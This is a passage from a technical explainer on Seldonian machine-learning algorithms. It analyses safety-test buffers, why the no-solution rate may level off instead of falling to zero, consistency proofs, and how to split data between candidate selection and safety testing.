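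4 · t(1−δ, B−1) / √B + 2 · t(1−δ, n₂−1) / √n₂

B is the batch size, the number of prompts in one training step. The method uses the factors 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness in experiments. With a batch of 100 prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, the batch term would be nearly thirteen times as large as the safety term, so almost all of the buffer would guard against noise in the training steps. A barrier is also awkward for a model with billions of parameters that learns by small steps, so the method instead subtracts a penalty from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training, depending on whether the predicted bound is above or below its limit.

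### What a buffer costs

A buffer keeps the candidate further from the limit than the test requires, which makes the model less accurate if the constraint is binding. This loss of accuracy can be calculated exactly for the invented job applicants. A line with slope w has a gap of 2(1 − w) and a true mean squared error of 3w² − 4w + 2. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, δ = 0.05 is split between the two directions, and the search estimates every line perfectly, so only the required width limits which lines it can accept. The table gives the squared error of the most accurate line the search would accept.

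| Width in the search, as a multiple of the test's width | 10,000 safety pairs | 100,000 safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no buffer) | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| √2 | 0.941 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.956 | 0.922 |
| 3 (separate terms, 20 percent candidate data) | 0.983 | 0.930 |

With unlimited data, every row would reach an error of about 0.908, which is the error of the best line whose gap is within the tolerance. Doubling the width raises the squared error by about 2.7 percent at 10,000 pairs and by less than 1 percent at 100,000. The constraint raises it much more, since the best unconstrained line has an error of 0.667. In this example, a buffer that is somewhat too large increases the error only slightly, while a candidate that fails the test leaves the user with no model.

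In the grades example, a gap can be at most 0.05, so the doubled width fits inside the limit only with about 390 safety pairs or more. With fewer pairs, every model is predicted to fail, and the score depends only on the predicted violations. The search then favors the model with the smallest gap and the least noisy errors, regardless of how well it predicts grades. Such a model has a good chance of passing the real test, which adds only half as much width. With small samples, an oversized buffer may therefore make the returned models less accurate than the data would allow, without lowering the solution rate.

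RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm that learns fair decision rules from logged decisions, also doubles the interval during its search. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) compared it on real data with a new method that limits the difference in average reward between two groups. The new method earned higher rewards with a similar or smaller difference between the groups. RobinHood was especially conservative on a drug data set with a tolerance of 0.03, which the paper attributes to checking the upper bound at every step of the search. The comparison does not separate the effect of the buffer from that of the interval width the safety test itself requires, so it gives only a rough idea of how much reward is lost to the buffer.

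### Estimating the chance of passing

A predicted bound sorts models into those that should pass the safety test and those that should fail. *CSPI-MT* (2024) instead estimates the probability of passing, for policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. It calculates this probability for each cutoff from the effect and variance measured on the tuning data and the size of the test set.

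These probabilities are only as accurate as the estimates behind them. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied AI systems that answer only when they seem reliable enough and otherwise pass the case on. A test had to show with high confidence that at least 90 percent of the answers were correct in each of several groups of cases. The designer could merge groups to give each test more data, and a planning program searched for the grouping it predicted would get the most traffic certified.

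When the program had the true error rates, it certified on average 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple rule that gave each group a similar amount of data. The gain fell to 0.5 points when the program had to estimate those rates. Noise in the estimates made some groupings look better than they were, and the program tended to choose those, though Priye and colleagues note that other errors also contributed to the drop.

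They then tried a remedy similar to the cross-validation of 2015, which reduced the overoptimism but did not remove it. The program proposed groupings using one part of the planning data and chose among them using another, which raised the gain to 6.0 points. Compared with a stronger baseline, which put the groups in random order before balancing them, the average gain was only 2.1 points and the median was zero.

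### Why a wrong prediction does not break the guarantee

If the prediction is too optimistic, the search picks a candidate with too little margin, or none, and the algorithm usually returns NSF. For example, suppose the search picks a grade model with a true gap of 0.07 because the gap looked like 0.02 in the candidate data. With 308 safety pairs and a limit of 0.05, that model passes the safety test about once in 400 tries. If the prediction is too pessimistic, the algorithm rejects accurate models that would have passed.

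Neither mistake can push the failure rate above δ, because a valid test passes any unsafe candidate with probability at most δ. The proof for the 2025 language-model method relies only on this step, not on the buffer.

How far the failure rate falls below δ depends on how often the search picks models that violate the constraints. On Mountain Car, the repeated 2015 algorithm had a failure rate below 0.6 percent for all three bounds, with and without cross-validation, compared with the allowed 5 percent.

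Designers can experiment freely with the search until they run the safety test, because the test protects the user from a bad search. In one version of their regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues add to the main objective a penalty on the gap, so that the algorithm aims for a small gap instead of settling just under the limit. The user must choose the penalty's weight, which is hard to do well. In ordinary penalized regression, too small a weight can lead to a discriminatory model. Here the safety test will reject such a model with high probability, so a poor choice of weight reduces accuracy or leads to NSF.

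## Whether the no-solution rate falls to zero as data grows

For a fixed model that satisfies the constraints by a positive margin, the no-solution rate falls exponentially as the safety data grow. But a learner picks a new candidate from every data set. When a constraint is binding, more data lets the search pick a candidate closer to the limit, so the candidate's margin shrinks along with the width of the safety test. If both shrink at the same rate, more data may not raise the solution rate.

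A Seldonian algorithm is consistent if its no-solution rate goes to zero as data grows, provided that some model satisfies the constraints. Researchers have proved that some Seldonian algorithms are consistent, but the basic t-test algorithm in UMass Amherst's tutorial appears not to be.

### The consistency theorem for RobinHood

In 2019 Metevier and colleagues proved consistency for RobinHood, the algorithm that learns fair decision rules from logged decisions. RobinHood's search contains a small positive constant, ξ, which makes it demand a predicted bound somewhat below zero, and not just at zero. The probability of NSF goes to zero as the data grow, under five assumptions:

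1. The set of policies has a measure of distance and splits into countably many pieces. Within each piece, the search's score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the scores of two policies differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The same holds for the value that the score approaches as data grow. Countably many policies are also enough to come within any chosen distance of all the others.
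2. The constraint g is a continuous function of its base variables, which are the averages, such as the error rate for women, that the user combines into the constraint.
3. Some policy θ* has g(θ*) ≤ −ε, where ε is greater than ξ.
4. For every policy, the estimated reward converges almost surely (that is, with probability one) to the true expected reward.
5. For every policy, the confidence intervals on the base variables converge almost surely to the true values.

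Hoeffding's inequality meets the last assumption, and so does the t-test as long as the standard deviation is finite.

The proof starts with a single fixed policy. As the candidate data grow, the policy's average converges to the true g, and the width that the search adds to it shrinks to zero, even if the search doubles that width. The predicted bound therefore converges to g. With enough data, the predicted bound for θ* is below −ξ, and the search scores θ* by its reward. A policy with g above −ξ/2 is either unfair or only barely fair. With enough data, its predicted bound is too high, and the search gives it a penalty score lower than any reward. The search therefore ranks θ* above every such policy, and the candidate it chooses has a margin of at least ξ/2.

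The safety test then computes an upper bound on that candidate's g from the safety data. This bound also converges to the true g, which is at most −ξ/2, so the probability that the bound falls below zero goes to one.

Under Assumption 3, some policy has a margin greater than ξ, so the search can also require a margin and still find a candidate. That requirement keeps the candidate away from the limit. If ξ were zero, the last step would fail, because the candidate's true g and the test's upper bound could both approach zero as the data grew. The bound could then keep falling on either side of zero, so its convergence would not determine whether the candidate passes.

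### Later proofs

*Beyond Prediction* deals with classifiers whose predictions have later consequences. For example, a social media platform may predict which posts will hold users' attention and then find that those posts polarize them. Weber, Metevier and colleagues, in *Beyond Prediction* (2025), built an algorithm called THEIA that constrains such consequences using only records from an earlier classifier. They adapted the RobinHood proof and showed that

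Pr( a(D) ≠ NSF and g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) → 1

as the number of records goes to infinity. So in the limit THEIA almost always returns a model, and the model satisfies the constraint. The proof is simpler than RobinHood's because THEIA's constraint is a single conditional average. But it needs the earlier classifier to have had some chance of making every prediction that a new model might make. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) had already given a similar result for ELF, a classifier that constrains the long-term effects of decisions on disadvantaged groups.

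THEIA's search accepts a model if its predicted bound is at most −ξ/4. Weber and colleagues say they chose this threshold instead of zero to ensure consistency. In their printed proof, they try to show that the search eventually rejects every model with g above −ξ/2, but a model with g = −0.4ξ will eventually have a predicted bound below −ξ/4, and the search will accept it. The proof can be fixed by showing instead that the search eventually rejects models with g above −ξ/8, which is enough because the safety test only requires a bound of at most zero.

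The smoothness assumption has a more serious gap. The single-policy argument shows that each predicted bound eventually becomes accurate, but the search compares all the models at once. Both proofs handle this by using a countable grid of models to represent the rest. If the grid is infinite, the predictions may never all be accurate at the same time.

An artificial example shows how the no-solution rate can fail to fall to zero. Suppose every record contains an endless list of coin tosses, and model number k does harm whenever toss k comes up heads. Each of these models does harm half the time, which violates the user's limit of at most 30 percent. There is also one safe model, which is less accurate. However many candidate records there are, some of the infinitely many models will do no harm on any of them. The search will choose such a model, and the safety test will almost certainly reject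 it. The no-solution rate therefore goes to one, even though the example meets all the assumptions, which permit a countably infinite set of models.

The theorem holds if a finite grid is enough, as is usual for a formula with a fixed number of weights, each within a fixed range. The example is more a warning about flexible models, because a search over a very rich set of models can stay overoptimistic until the data set is enormous.

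### How much the theorem promises

In NeurIPS's published reviews of the RobinHood paper, *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), reviewers differed over Assumption 3. One called it "a very strong assumption that should be relaxed somewhat". Another pointed out that a policy that acts uniformly at random would always satisfy a constraint such as equal opportunity, and asked why the algorithm should ever return NSF in that case.

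The assumption is stronger for some constraints than for others. Some constraints have an easy solution with a large margin, and Assumption 3 then holds as long as ξ is smaller than that margin. For example, the hospital could satisfy its limit on missed tumors by treating every tumor as malignant. Other constraints conflict, like the two demands in the invented applicant problem, and no model satisfies them.

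A third situation arises when the user asks that a new model do no more harm than the present one. UMass' *Advanced Topics* describes this type of constraint, in which g is the new model's rate of undesirable outcomes minus the present model's. The present model then has g = 0, exactly at the limit. Assumption 3 requires some other model to be better by more than ξ, and no such model exists if the present one is already close to the best possible.

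The designer also has to fix the constant ξ before knowing what margins are available. In the grades example, with a limit of 0.05 and ξ = 0.01, the theorem covers only cases in which some model has a gap below 0.04. A smaller ξ covers more cases, but more data is needed before it starts to help.

These theorems guarantee that the no-solution rate gets as low as the user likes with enough data, but they don't establish how fast it falls. An algorithm that needed a billion records to get the rate down to 50 percent could still be consistent. One of the NeurIPS reviewers noted that the RobinHood paper doesn't give the exact sample complexity, and the THEIA proof doesn't either.

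### A simulation that levels off at 80 percent

The tutorial's t-test algorithm has no ξ, and its solution rate in the regression example leveled off around 80 percent.

The example is simple enough to work out by hand. In UMass' *Simple Problem*, the input X follows a standard normal distribution, and the output Y equals X plus standard normal noise. A line with slope w and intercept c has a mean squared error of

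MSE = 1 + (1 − w)² + c²

The best line has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and an error of 1. The user requires an error between 1.25 and 2.0. On a chart of slope against intercept, the acceptable lines form a ring around the best line, with an inner radius of 0.5 and an outer radius of 1. The search moves as close to the center as it can, so the lower limit on error is binding.

Many models are acceptable here. For example, a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.79 has an error of about 1.62, which is inside the allowed range and more than 0.37 from either end. Assumption 3 therefore holds by a wide margin, but about a fifth of the runs returned NSF even with tens of thousands of records.

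UMass Amherst also plotted the error of the returned lines. The error was near the middle of the range at small data sizes and fell towards 1.25 as the data grew. The search used the extra data to lower the error, which also lowered the margin.

The tutorial leaves open whether the algorithm is consistent, even if the search always finds the line with the best score. UMass lists this as an open problem and says the team designed the algorithm that it did prove consistent "explicitly to facilitate this proof".

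### Why the solution rate stops rising

A short calculation gives the height of the plateau. As before, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of candidate and safety records, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurements of g. z is short for the normal quantile z(1−δ), which is 1.28 for the tutorial's δ of 0.1. The search multiplies the test's width by λ, which is 2 in the tutorial.

Because the constraint is binding, the search stops at a model whose predicted bound is almost exactly zero:

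mean₁ + λ · σ · z / √n₂ = 0

The candidate's average on the candidate data is therefore −λσz/√n₂. Its true g differs from that average by a random error with standard deviation σ/√n₁. Its average on the safety data, mean₂, differs from the true g by another random error, with standard deviation σ/√n₂. The candidate passes if mean₂ + σz/√n₂ is at most zero, which means that

(sum of the two errors) ≤ (λ − 1) · σ · z / √n₂

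The errors come from separate data, so their sum has a standard deviation of σ·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Dividing both sides by this gives

solution rate ≈ Φ( (λ − 1) · z / √(1 + n₂/n₁) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Both σ and the total number of records have dropped out, and only the ratio n₂/n₁ remains.

Without a buffer, λ is 1 and the solution rate is 50 percent for any amount of data. The tutorial uses λ = 2 and puts 40 percent of its data into the candidate set and 60 percent into the safety set, a split that UMass' *Safety Test* calls arbitrary. So n₂/n₁ is 1.5, the number inside Φ is 1.28/1.58 = 0.81, and the predicted solution rate is 79 percent. This agrees with the simulation, where the observed rate is near 80 percent with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points over 1,000 runs.

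At 1,024 records, the search typically aims for a line with an error of about 1.45, which is 0.20 above the lower limit. The safety test's own width takes up 0.10 of that, leaving a margin of 0.10 to absorb random error with a combined standard deviation of 0.124. At 65,536 records, the search aims for about 1.273, and the margin is only 0.011, against a standard deviation of 0.014. The margin is 0.81 standard deviations in both cases, because each time the data quadruple, both the random error and the margin the search leaves for it halve.

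The calculation also gives a failure rate of about 0.1 percent, compared with a highest rate of 0.5 percent in the tutorial's runs.

A smaller δ raises the plateau. The buffer is a multiple of z, which grows as δ shrinks, so a stricter test also makes the search leave a wider margin. With λ = 2 and the same split, the solution rate levels off at 85 percent for δ = 0.05 and at 93 percent for δ = 0.01. The wider margin also means that the learner needs more data before any model can satisfy it.

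The formula does not apply to small data sets. In the tutorial, the search has to fit a doubled width on both sides of a range only 0.75 wide, which takes roughly 350 records. With fewer records, the search predicts that no line will pass and picks the one with the smallest predicted violation.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a single constraint binds. If two constraints bind and their errors are independent, both errors have to be favorable, and a plateau of 79 percent drops to about 62 percent. The tutorial has two limits, but with a few thousand records or more, the upper one is too far from the candidate to matter.

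It also assumes that the averages are normally distributed. Squared errors are skewed, but their averages are close to normal at the larger sizes.

The assumption most likely to fail on other problems is that the search does not overfit. The formula assumes that only chance separates the candidate's error on the candidate data from its true error, ignoring the overoptimism that comes from comparing many models. The tutorial's problem mostly avoids this overoptimism because its objective and its binding constraint concern the same quantity. The search looks for the lowest observed error that is still far enough above 1.25, so it gains almost nothing by favoring lines whose observed error is misleading.

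In most problems the objective and the constraint differ, as with accuracy and fairness, and the search can improve the objective by choosing models that look fairer than they are. If this makes the candidate's average look better by one standard error of the candidate data, the predicted solution rate with the tutorial's settings falls from 79 to 51 percent. At two standard errors, it falls to 23 percent. For a model with a fixed number of weights, this overoptimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, like the other terms, so overfitting lowers the plateau in the solution rate but does not make the rate rise with more data.

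The agreement between 79 percent and "around 80" is only one data point, and the optimizer could have caused some of the NSF results by getting stuck. Rerunning the tutorial's public code could test the formula further. With the same split and δ, the plateau should be at 50 percent without the doubling and at about 95 percent with a tripled width.

If the formula is right, the answer to the tutorial's open question is that the algorithm is not consistent when a constraint binds.

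### When more data helps

If the constraint is slack, the most accurate model satisfies it with a margin that stays the same as data accumulate. Suppose the tutorial's user asked only for an error below 2.0. The best line has an error of 1, which leaves a margin of 1, and by the t-test formula it would pass 99 times in 100 with about 30 safety records. With more records, the no-solution rate would fall exponentially.

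A constraint that is only slightly slack behaves like a binding one until there is enough data. In the grades example, with a standard deviation of 0.3 and δ = 0.05, suppose the most accurate model is 0.01 below the limit. The doubled width stays above 0.01 until there are about 9,700 safety pairs, so the search has to avoid the most accurate model until then. The solution rate can therefore stay flat over several doublings of the data and start rising again later.

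When the constraint is truly binding, the solution rate approaches 100 percent only if the buffer shrinks more slowly than 1/√m, where m is the total number of records. RobinHood and THEIA meet this condition by adding a constant that does not shrink. Another way is to let the multiplier λ grow slowly with m, which can be done freely in the search because the safety test stays the same.

The table applies the calculation to the tutorial's problem. The middle column adds a fixed 0.05 to the doubled width. In the last column, λ starts at 2 for 1,024 records and grows in proportion to m^(1/6), reaching 4 at 65,536. Each cell gives the solution rate, then the candidate's typical squared error (lower is better).

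| Records | λ = 2 | λ = 2, plus a fixed 0.05 | λ growing as m^(1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 79%, 1.452 | 89%, 1.507 | 79%, 1.452 |
| 4,096 | 79%, 1.345 | 95%, 1.398 | 89%, 1.372 |
| 16,384 | 79%, 1.296 | 99.4%, 1.348 | 96%, 1.325 |
| 65,536 | 79%, 1.273 | over 99.9%, 1.323 | 99.2%, 1.296 |
| Unlimited | 79%, 1.250 | 100%, 1.300 | 100%, 1.250 |

The fixed buffer raises the solution rate fastest, but it keeps the model at least 0.05 from the limit, however much data the user collects. The growing multiplier raises the solution rate more slowly, but its loss of accuracy eventually disappears. At 65,536 records, it cuts the no-solution rate from 21 percent to under 1 percent and raises the squared error by less than 2 percent.

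In this calculation, any multiplier λ that grows without limit will bring the no-solution rate to zero, and the loss will also vanish if λ grows more slowly than √m. The separate-terms buffer described earlier has no such growth because both of its terms shrink as 1/√m. It too leads to a plateau, which for the t-test would be about 84 percent with the tutorial's split and δ.

The loss in accuracy is roughly the size of the buffer times the rate at which the main objective improves as the user loosens the limit. In the tutorial's problem this rate is exactly 1, because the limit and the objective measure the same thing. For the invented job applicants with a tolerance of 0.1, it is about 0.85, so an extra buffer of 0.01 on the gap raises the squared error by about 0.0085.

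A very small fixed buffer does little harm but needs a lot of data to take effect. With a fixed buffer of 0.01 in the tutorial's problem, the predicted solution rate is only about 81 percent at 1,024 records and reaches 95 percent at roughly 90,000. A learner can therefore satisfy the consistency theorem and still return NSF about a fifth of the time, even with all the data its user can collect.

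## How to divide the data between choosing and testing

The designer of a Seldonian algorithm has to decide how to split the records between candidate data and safety data, since each record can be used in only one. More candidate data helps the search find a better model and makes its predicted bound more accurate. More safety data shrinks the margin that the safety test adds to the model's average.

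Suppose there are 1,000 measurements with a standard deviation of 0.3, δ = 0.05, and the limit is 0.05, as in the grades example. If 200 of the measurements are candidate data, a model's average in the search has a standard error of about 0.021, and the safety test adds a width of about 0.017, so the model passes if its average gap in the safety data is at most 0.033. If 800 are candidate data, the standard error falls to 0.011, but the width doubles to 0.035, so the gap can be at most 0.015.

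### The proportions in use

Designers have mostly fixed the split in advance. The 2015 policy algorithm and the 2017 regression algorithms use 20 percent of the data as candidate data, and the tutorial algorithm uses an arbitrary 40 percent. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Fairness for Automated Loan Approval Systems*, a tutorial that trains a credit-risk classifier on the records of 1,000 people, also uses 40 percent as candidate data and the other 60 percent as safety data. The toolkit has no default split, so users must choose one. UMass says that the best way to split the data is an open question.

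### A rule for the best split

A rough calculation shows when each of these proportions makes sense. Let Δ be the margin of the model that the search would choose with unlimited candidate data. If the model is a formula with a fixed number of weights, choosing it from only n₁ candidate records typically shifts the weights by an amount proportional to 1/√n₁. Since g changes roughly in proportion to the shift in the weights, suppose that this error reduces the margin by A/√n₁ for some constant A.

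The safety test uses up B/√n₂. By the t-test formula for a fixed model, B = σ·(z(1−δ) + z(1−β)), where β is the no-solution rate that the user accepts. The algorithm then returns a solution at the desired rate if

A/√n₁ + B/√n₂ ≤ Δ

One more candidate record lowers the first cost by about A/(2·n₁^(3/2)), and one more safety record lowers the second by about B/(2·n₂^(3/2)). At the best split these savings are equal, because otherwise the designer could gain by moving a record across. Setting them equal gives

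n₁/n₂ = (A/B)^(2/3)

and putting this back into the first formula gives the smallest total that works:

n₁ + n₂ = (A^(2/3) + B^(2/3))³ / Δ²

With the earlier values of σ = 0.3, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, B is 0.878. Suppose the learning constant A is an eighth of the testing constant B. Since (1/8)^(2/3) = 1/4, the best split uses 20% of the data to choose the candidate and 80% to test it. For Δ = 0.05 the total is about 600 records, compared with about 308 if the algorithm were given the model and only had to test it.

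Only about 120 of those 600 records are candidate data. The other 174 or so extra records go into the safety test, because learning uses up 0.01 of the margin, leaving 0.04 for the test.

The designer rarely knows A. The next table shows how many extra records a wrong guess requires. It gives the total number of records needed under different splits, with the same B and Δ.

| Learning cost | Best split | Records at the best split | At 20/80 | At 40/60 | At 50/50 |
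|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = B/8 | 20/80 | 600 | 600 | 680 | 780 |
| A = B/2 | 39/61 | 1,340 | 1,540 | 1,340 | 1,390 |
| A = B | 50/50 | 2,470 | 3,470 | 2,540 | 2,470 |
| A = 2B | 61/39 | 5,340 | 9,630 | 6,110 | 5,550 |

Choosing a fixed split means guessing A, which measures how demanding learning is relative to testing. The 20/80 split is best if A is 1/8, and 40/60 is best if A is a little over 1/2. The 20/80 split needs 40 percent more data than necessary when A is 1, and 80 percent more when A is 2. In this table, the 40/60 split never needs more than about 15 percent extra. UMass may have picked 40/60 arbitrarily, but it is a sensible choice for a designer who knows nothing about A.

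### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the learning error falls as 1/√n₁, which makes the best proportions for the split the same for any amount of data. If the error fell faster, as 1/n₁, the best n₁ would grow only as n₂^(3/4), and the candidate share would shrink with more data. For very flexible models, the error tends to fall more slowly than 1/√n₁, so the candidate share should grow with more data.

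It also assumes a fixed margin Δ to spend. When the constraint binds, the model the search would choose with unlimited data sits at the limit and has no margin, so the designer has to decide how far from the limit the search should aim. The calculation behind the 79 percent plateau covers this case. For a 90 percent solution rate, and with a search that does not overfit, the distance has to be

distance = σ · ( z(1−δ)/√n₂ + 1.28 · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

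The first term is the test's width, and the second allows for random error in both the candidate average and the safety average. A shorter distance means a more accurate model.

With 10,000 records, σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the distance is shortest, at 0.0142, when about 36 percent of the data is used to choose the candidate and 64 percent to test it. It is hardly longer at 40/60, and it rises to 0.0147 at 50/50, 0.0151 at 20/80 and 0.0206 at 80/20. If overfitting makes the candidate look better than it is by one standard error of the candidate data, the search has to aim further away to compensate, and the best candidate share rises to about 45 percent. If overfitting makes it look better by two standard errors, the best share is slightly over half.

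Changing the split is a poor way to raise the solution rate here. With the tutorial's doubled width and δ of 0.1, the same calculation predicts that going from 40/60 to 80/20 would raise the plateau from 79 to 87 percent, but would also raise the typical squared error at 4,096 records from 1.345 to 1.422. Keeping the 40/60 split and multiplying the width by 2.4 instead of 2 would give the same 87 percent with an error of 1.366.

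Constraints on rare outcomes also set a minimum size for the safety data, and no formula for the ratio includes this minimum. A 5 percent limit, for example, requires 59 critical cases. If a user has 100 critical cases, a 40/60 split leaves 60 for the test, just enough to meet the minimum. An even split leaves only 50, so the algorithm can never validly return a model.

### Choosing the split by simulation

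Instead of guessing A, a designer can rehearse the whole procedure at several splits and see which passes most often. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch* does this in software. Given a list of possible safety fractions, it works roughly as follows:

1. It divides the data into candidate data and safety data, and uses only the candidate data for the rehearsals.
2. It draws records from the candidate data, with replacement, to build a mock candidate set and a mock safety set. Their sizes depend on the fraction it is evaluating.
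3. It runs the full algorithm on the mock sets. The search chooses a model from the mock candidate set, and the safety test accepts or rejects it using the mock safety set.
4. It repeats this many times. The share of runs that pass is the estimated solution rate for that fraction.
5. It compares the fractions and returns the best one, together with the real data divided accordingly.

The user sets the number of trials. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.utils.hyperparam_utils* can also put a confidence bound on the estimated pass rate, using either a t-test or the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for proportions. These bounds are wide when there are few trials. If 80 of 100 trials pass, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent. If two data splits each pass about 80 percent of the time, the estimated difference between their pass rates has a standard error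 of nearly 6 points, so a user who runs 100 trials of each will often pick the wrong one.

The designer has to choose the fraction without using the final safety data, because that choice influences which model the algorithm tests. If the designer tried five fractions on those data and kept one whose model passed, the failure rate could reach 5δ.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) uses the same data to choose a setting and to bound its loss of accuracy, so the bound for the chosen setting is too optimistic. The paper studies language models that process their input in repeated loops and can stop early. For each benchmark and stopping policy, its selection rule chooses among up to 204 settings and requires an upper bound on the loss of accuracy to be at most one percentage point. The paper describes this rule as a heuristic.

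A record used in a rehearsal also cannot return to the safety data, because the final test would then include records used to choose the split. A search over fractions can therefore start with a small candidate set and move untouched safety records into it as needed, but it can't move records back.

The rehearsals are also imperfect because they treat the candidate data as if they were the whole population. *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022), which reruns selection procedures on resampled data, explains that such reruns estimate a probability under the resampling distribution, not the true one. The two probabilities become close in large samples, but a candidate set may be small.

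Suppose there are 200 candidate records and 800 safety records, σ is 0.3 and the model's true margin is 0.03. The model would pass the real test about 88 percent of the time. If the 200 records understate the margin by one standard error, the rehearsals will pass about 21 percent of the time. If they overstate it by one standard error, the rehearsals will pass almost every time, and the search will have little basis for preferring one fraction over another. *CSPI-MT* describes the problem of overstatement in its own setting. When the estimates come from a small tuning set, the predicted chances of passing are too high, and in noisy data the chosen policy passes the real test less often.

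The mock sets can also overlap. If the software draws a mock candidate set of 200 and a mock safety set of 800 from the same 200 records, about 63 percent of the mock safety records will also be in the mock candidate set. The mock test would then partly reuse data the search had already fitted, which hides overfitting. The Seldonian Toolkit's optional sampling pools would prevent this if the two mock sets come from separate pools.

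The search for a split also maximizes only the chance of returning a solution. A split that leaves little data for choosing a model may often pass the test with a mediocre one, so a user who cares about accuracy needs to look at both accuracy and the chance of returning a solution.

The toolkit's documentation contains no experiments on choosing the fraction automatically. Hoag and colleagues' paper on the toolkit describes the split and the safety test but doesn't mention the automatic choice. Neither source therefore shows that it beats a fixed 40/60 split, and in the table above even the best possible choice saves at most 15 percent of the data compared with 40/60.

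### How related methods divide their data

Split conformal prediction, a method for putting a reliable interval around a prediction, also requires dividing the data. The user fits a model on n₁ training records and measures the size of its errors on n₂ calibration records. For 90 percent coverage, the user takes roughly the 90th percentile of those errors and adds it to and subtracts it from each new prediction. The promised coverage holds for any split, as does the guarantee of a valid safety test. A bad split makes the intervals too long, whereas in a Seldonian algorithm it leads to NSF or a worse model.

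In *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026) worked out which split between training and calibration data gives the shortest intervals. For linear regression, the two sets should grow in proportion. In simulations with five inputs and 100 to 2,000 records, roughly equal halves gave the shortest intervals. For more flexible models, the training share should be much larger and rise with the amount of data. With 2,000 records and five inputs, the best training share was about 91 percent for kernel regression, which predicts by averaging nearby records, and over 90 percent for a neural network.

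Cross-validation shows a similar pattern. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, chose the hold-out size that minimizes the sum of the model's prediction loss and the variance of its estimated loss. In one example, they predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, using 4,177 records. The best hold-out size was between 221 and 951 records for a linear model, depending on how much noise they assumed, and between 143 and 450 for a random forest, a more flexible model built from many decision trees. The random forest also needed more training data on most of their other data sets, with one exception in a small diabetes study.

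Both results suggest that the designer of a Seldonian algorithm should give a flexible model a larger candidate share than a linear one. Flexible models have a larger A in the two-thirds rule. For least squares with d inputs and noise of variance 1, Das and colleagues give the expected squared error from estimating the weights as d/(n₁ − d − 1). The loan tutorial has 59 input columns after preparation. Its classifier is not a least squares model, but the formula gives a rough idea of the error from learning that many weights. The expected error is 0.17 with 400 candidate records and 0.42 with the 200 left by a 20/80 split.

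The proportions used in conformal prediction do not carry over to safety tests, because noise in the test matters more when the result is pass or fail. In conformal prediction, the extra average interval length caused by a small calibration set shrinks as 1/n₂, whereas the confidence width in a safety test shrinks only as 1/√n₂. Das and colleagues choose the split so that the losses from limited training and calibration data shrink at the same rate. For kernel regression with five inputs, this means that n₁ grows as n₂^(9/4). The same balancing for a safety test gives n₂^(9/8), so the candidate share would rise much more slowly as the data grow.

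Cross-validation tolerates even noisier estimates. McAlinn and Takanashi found that the best hold-out was usually between 5 and 25 percent of the data, far below the 60 or 80 percent in Seldonian algorithms. Their rule penalizes the variance of the estimate, which is small compared with the loss. For the linear abalone model at the highest noise level they considered, the loss is about 3.94 and the variance with 951 test records is about 0.017. A safety test needs a margin at least as large as a multiple of the standard deviation, which is 0.13 here, nearly eight times the variance.

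McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that no single split is best for every problem. Their noise level is much like A in the two-thirds rule, because it cannot be determined from the data and every conventional split assumes some value for it. They suggest checking which splits stay close to the best over a plausible range of noise levels. The table of splits above does the same for A.

Das and colleagues also give a way to find a split that takes less computation than rehearsing with the full amount of data. They cut the data into separate subsets, try several splits on each, average the best ones, and use the theory to extrapolate to the full size. On a data set about the strength of concrete, with 824 records for training and calibration, four subsets of 206 records gave an average best training share of 66 percent. The extrapolation gave 88 percent, which agreed with their results on all 824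 records. A Seldonian version could use subsets of the candidate data and compare splits by estimated solution rate instead of interval length. It would need a new extrapolation formula, because the width of the test shrinks at a different rate.

### The luck of a single split

Even with the right proportions, a single random split can give poor results. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) studied this for policies learned from past records. The usual way to choose a learning algorithm and its settings is to train each combination on one part of the data and compare the resulting policies on the other. The paper compared six combinations over ten random splits of data from 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. Both the estimated and the true performance of the policies varied widely from split to split.

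They also proved that for some problems a single split has a substantial chance of choosing the wrong combination, while averaging over more and more splits leads to the right one. Their proof uses a problem in which successful runs are rare. If all of them land on one side of the split, either the learner has no successes to train on or the evaluation cannot identify a good policy. They add that an uneven split such as 80/20 can make this worse. If a data set contains five successful runs, a random 20 percent of the data will miss all of them about a third of the time, while a random half will miss them all only 3 percent of the time. Giving the candidate data only 20 percent is therefore risky when they have to contain a few rare and informative records.

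Nie and colleagues recommend averaging over many splits to choose the algorithm and settings, then training the final policy on the entire data set. A Seldonian algorithm can take the first step within its candidate data, as the 2015 algorithm did when it used cross-validation to choose how far to move from the initial policy. It cannot retrain on all the data after the safety test, because the retrained model would be untested. Priye and colleagues kept part of the benefit of retraining on more data. After choosing a grouping of cases, they refitted their scoring model on all the planning data before using a separate set of certification data.

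Averaging cannot help the safety test in the same way. If a user who gets NSF shuffles the records, splits them again and reruns the algorithm until a solution passes, each new split counts as another attempt, so the kδ bound for repeated tests applies too.

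## Ways to get more from the same data

Even with a well-chosen split, a learner that tests one model once uses each record either to choose the model or to test its safety, but not both. If the search picks badly, the safety data may hold strong evidence for the second-ranked model, but the algorithm never tests that model.

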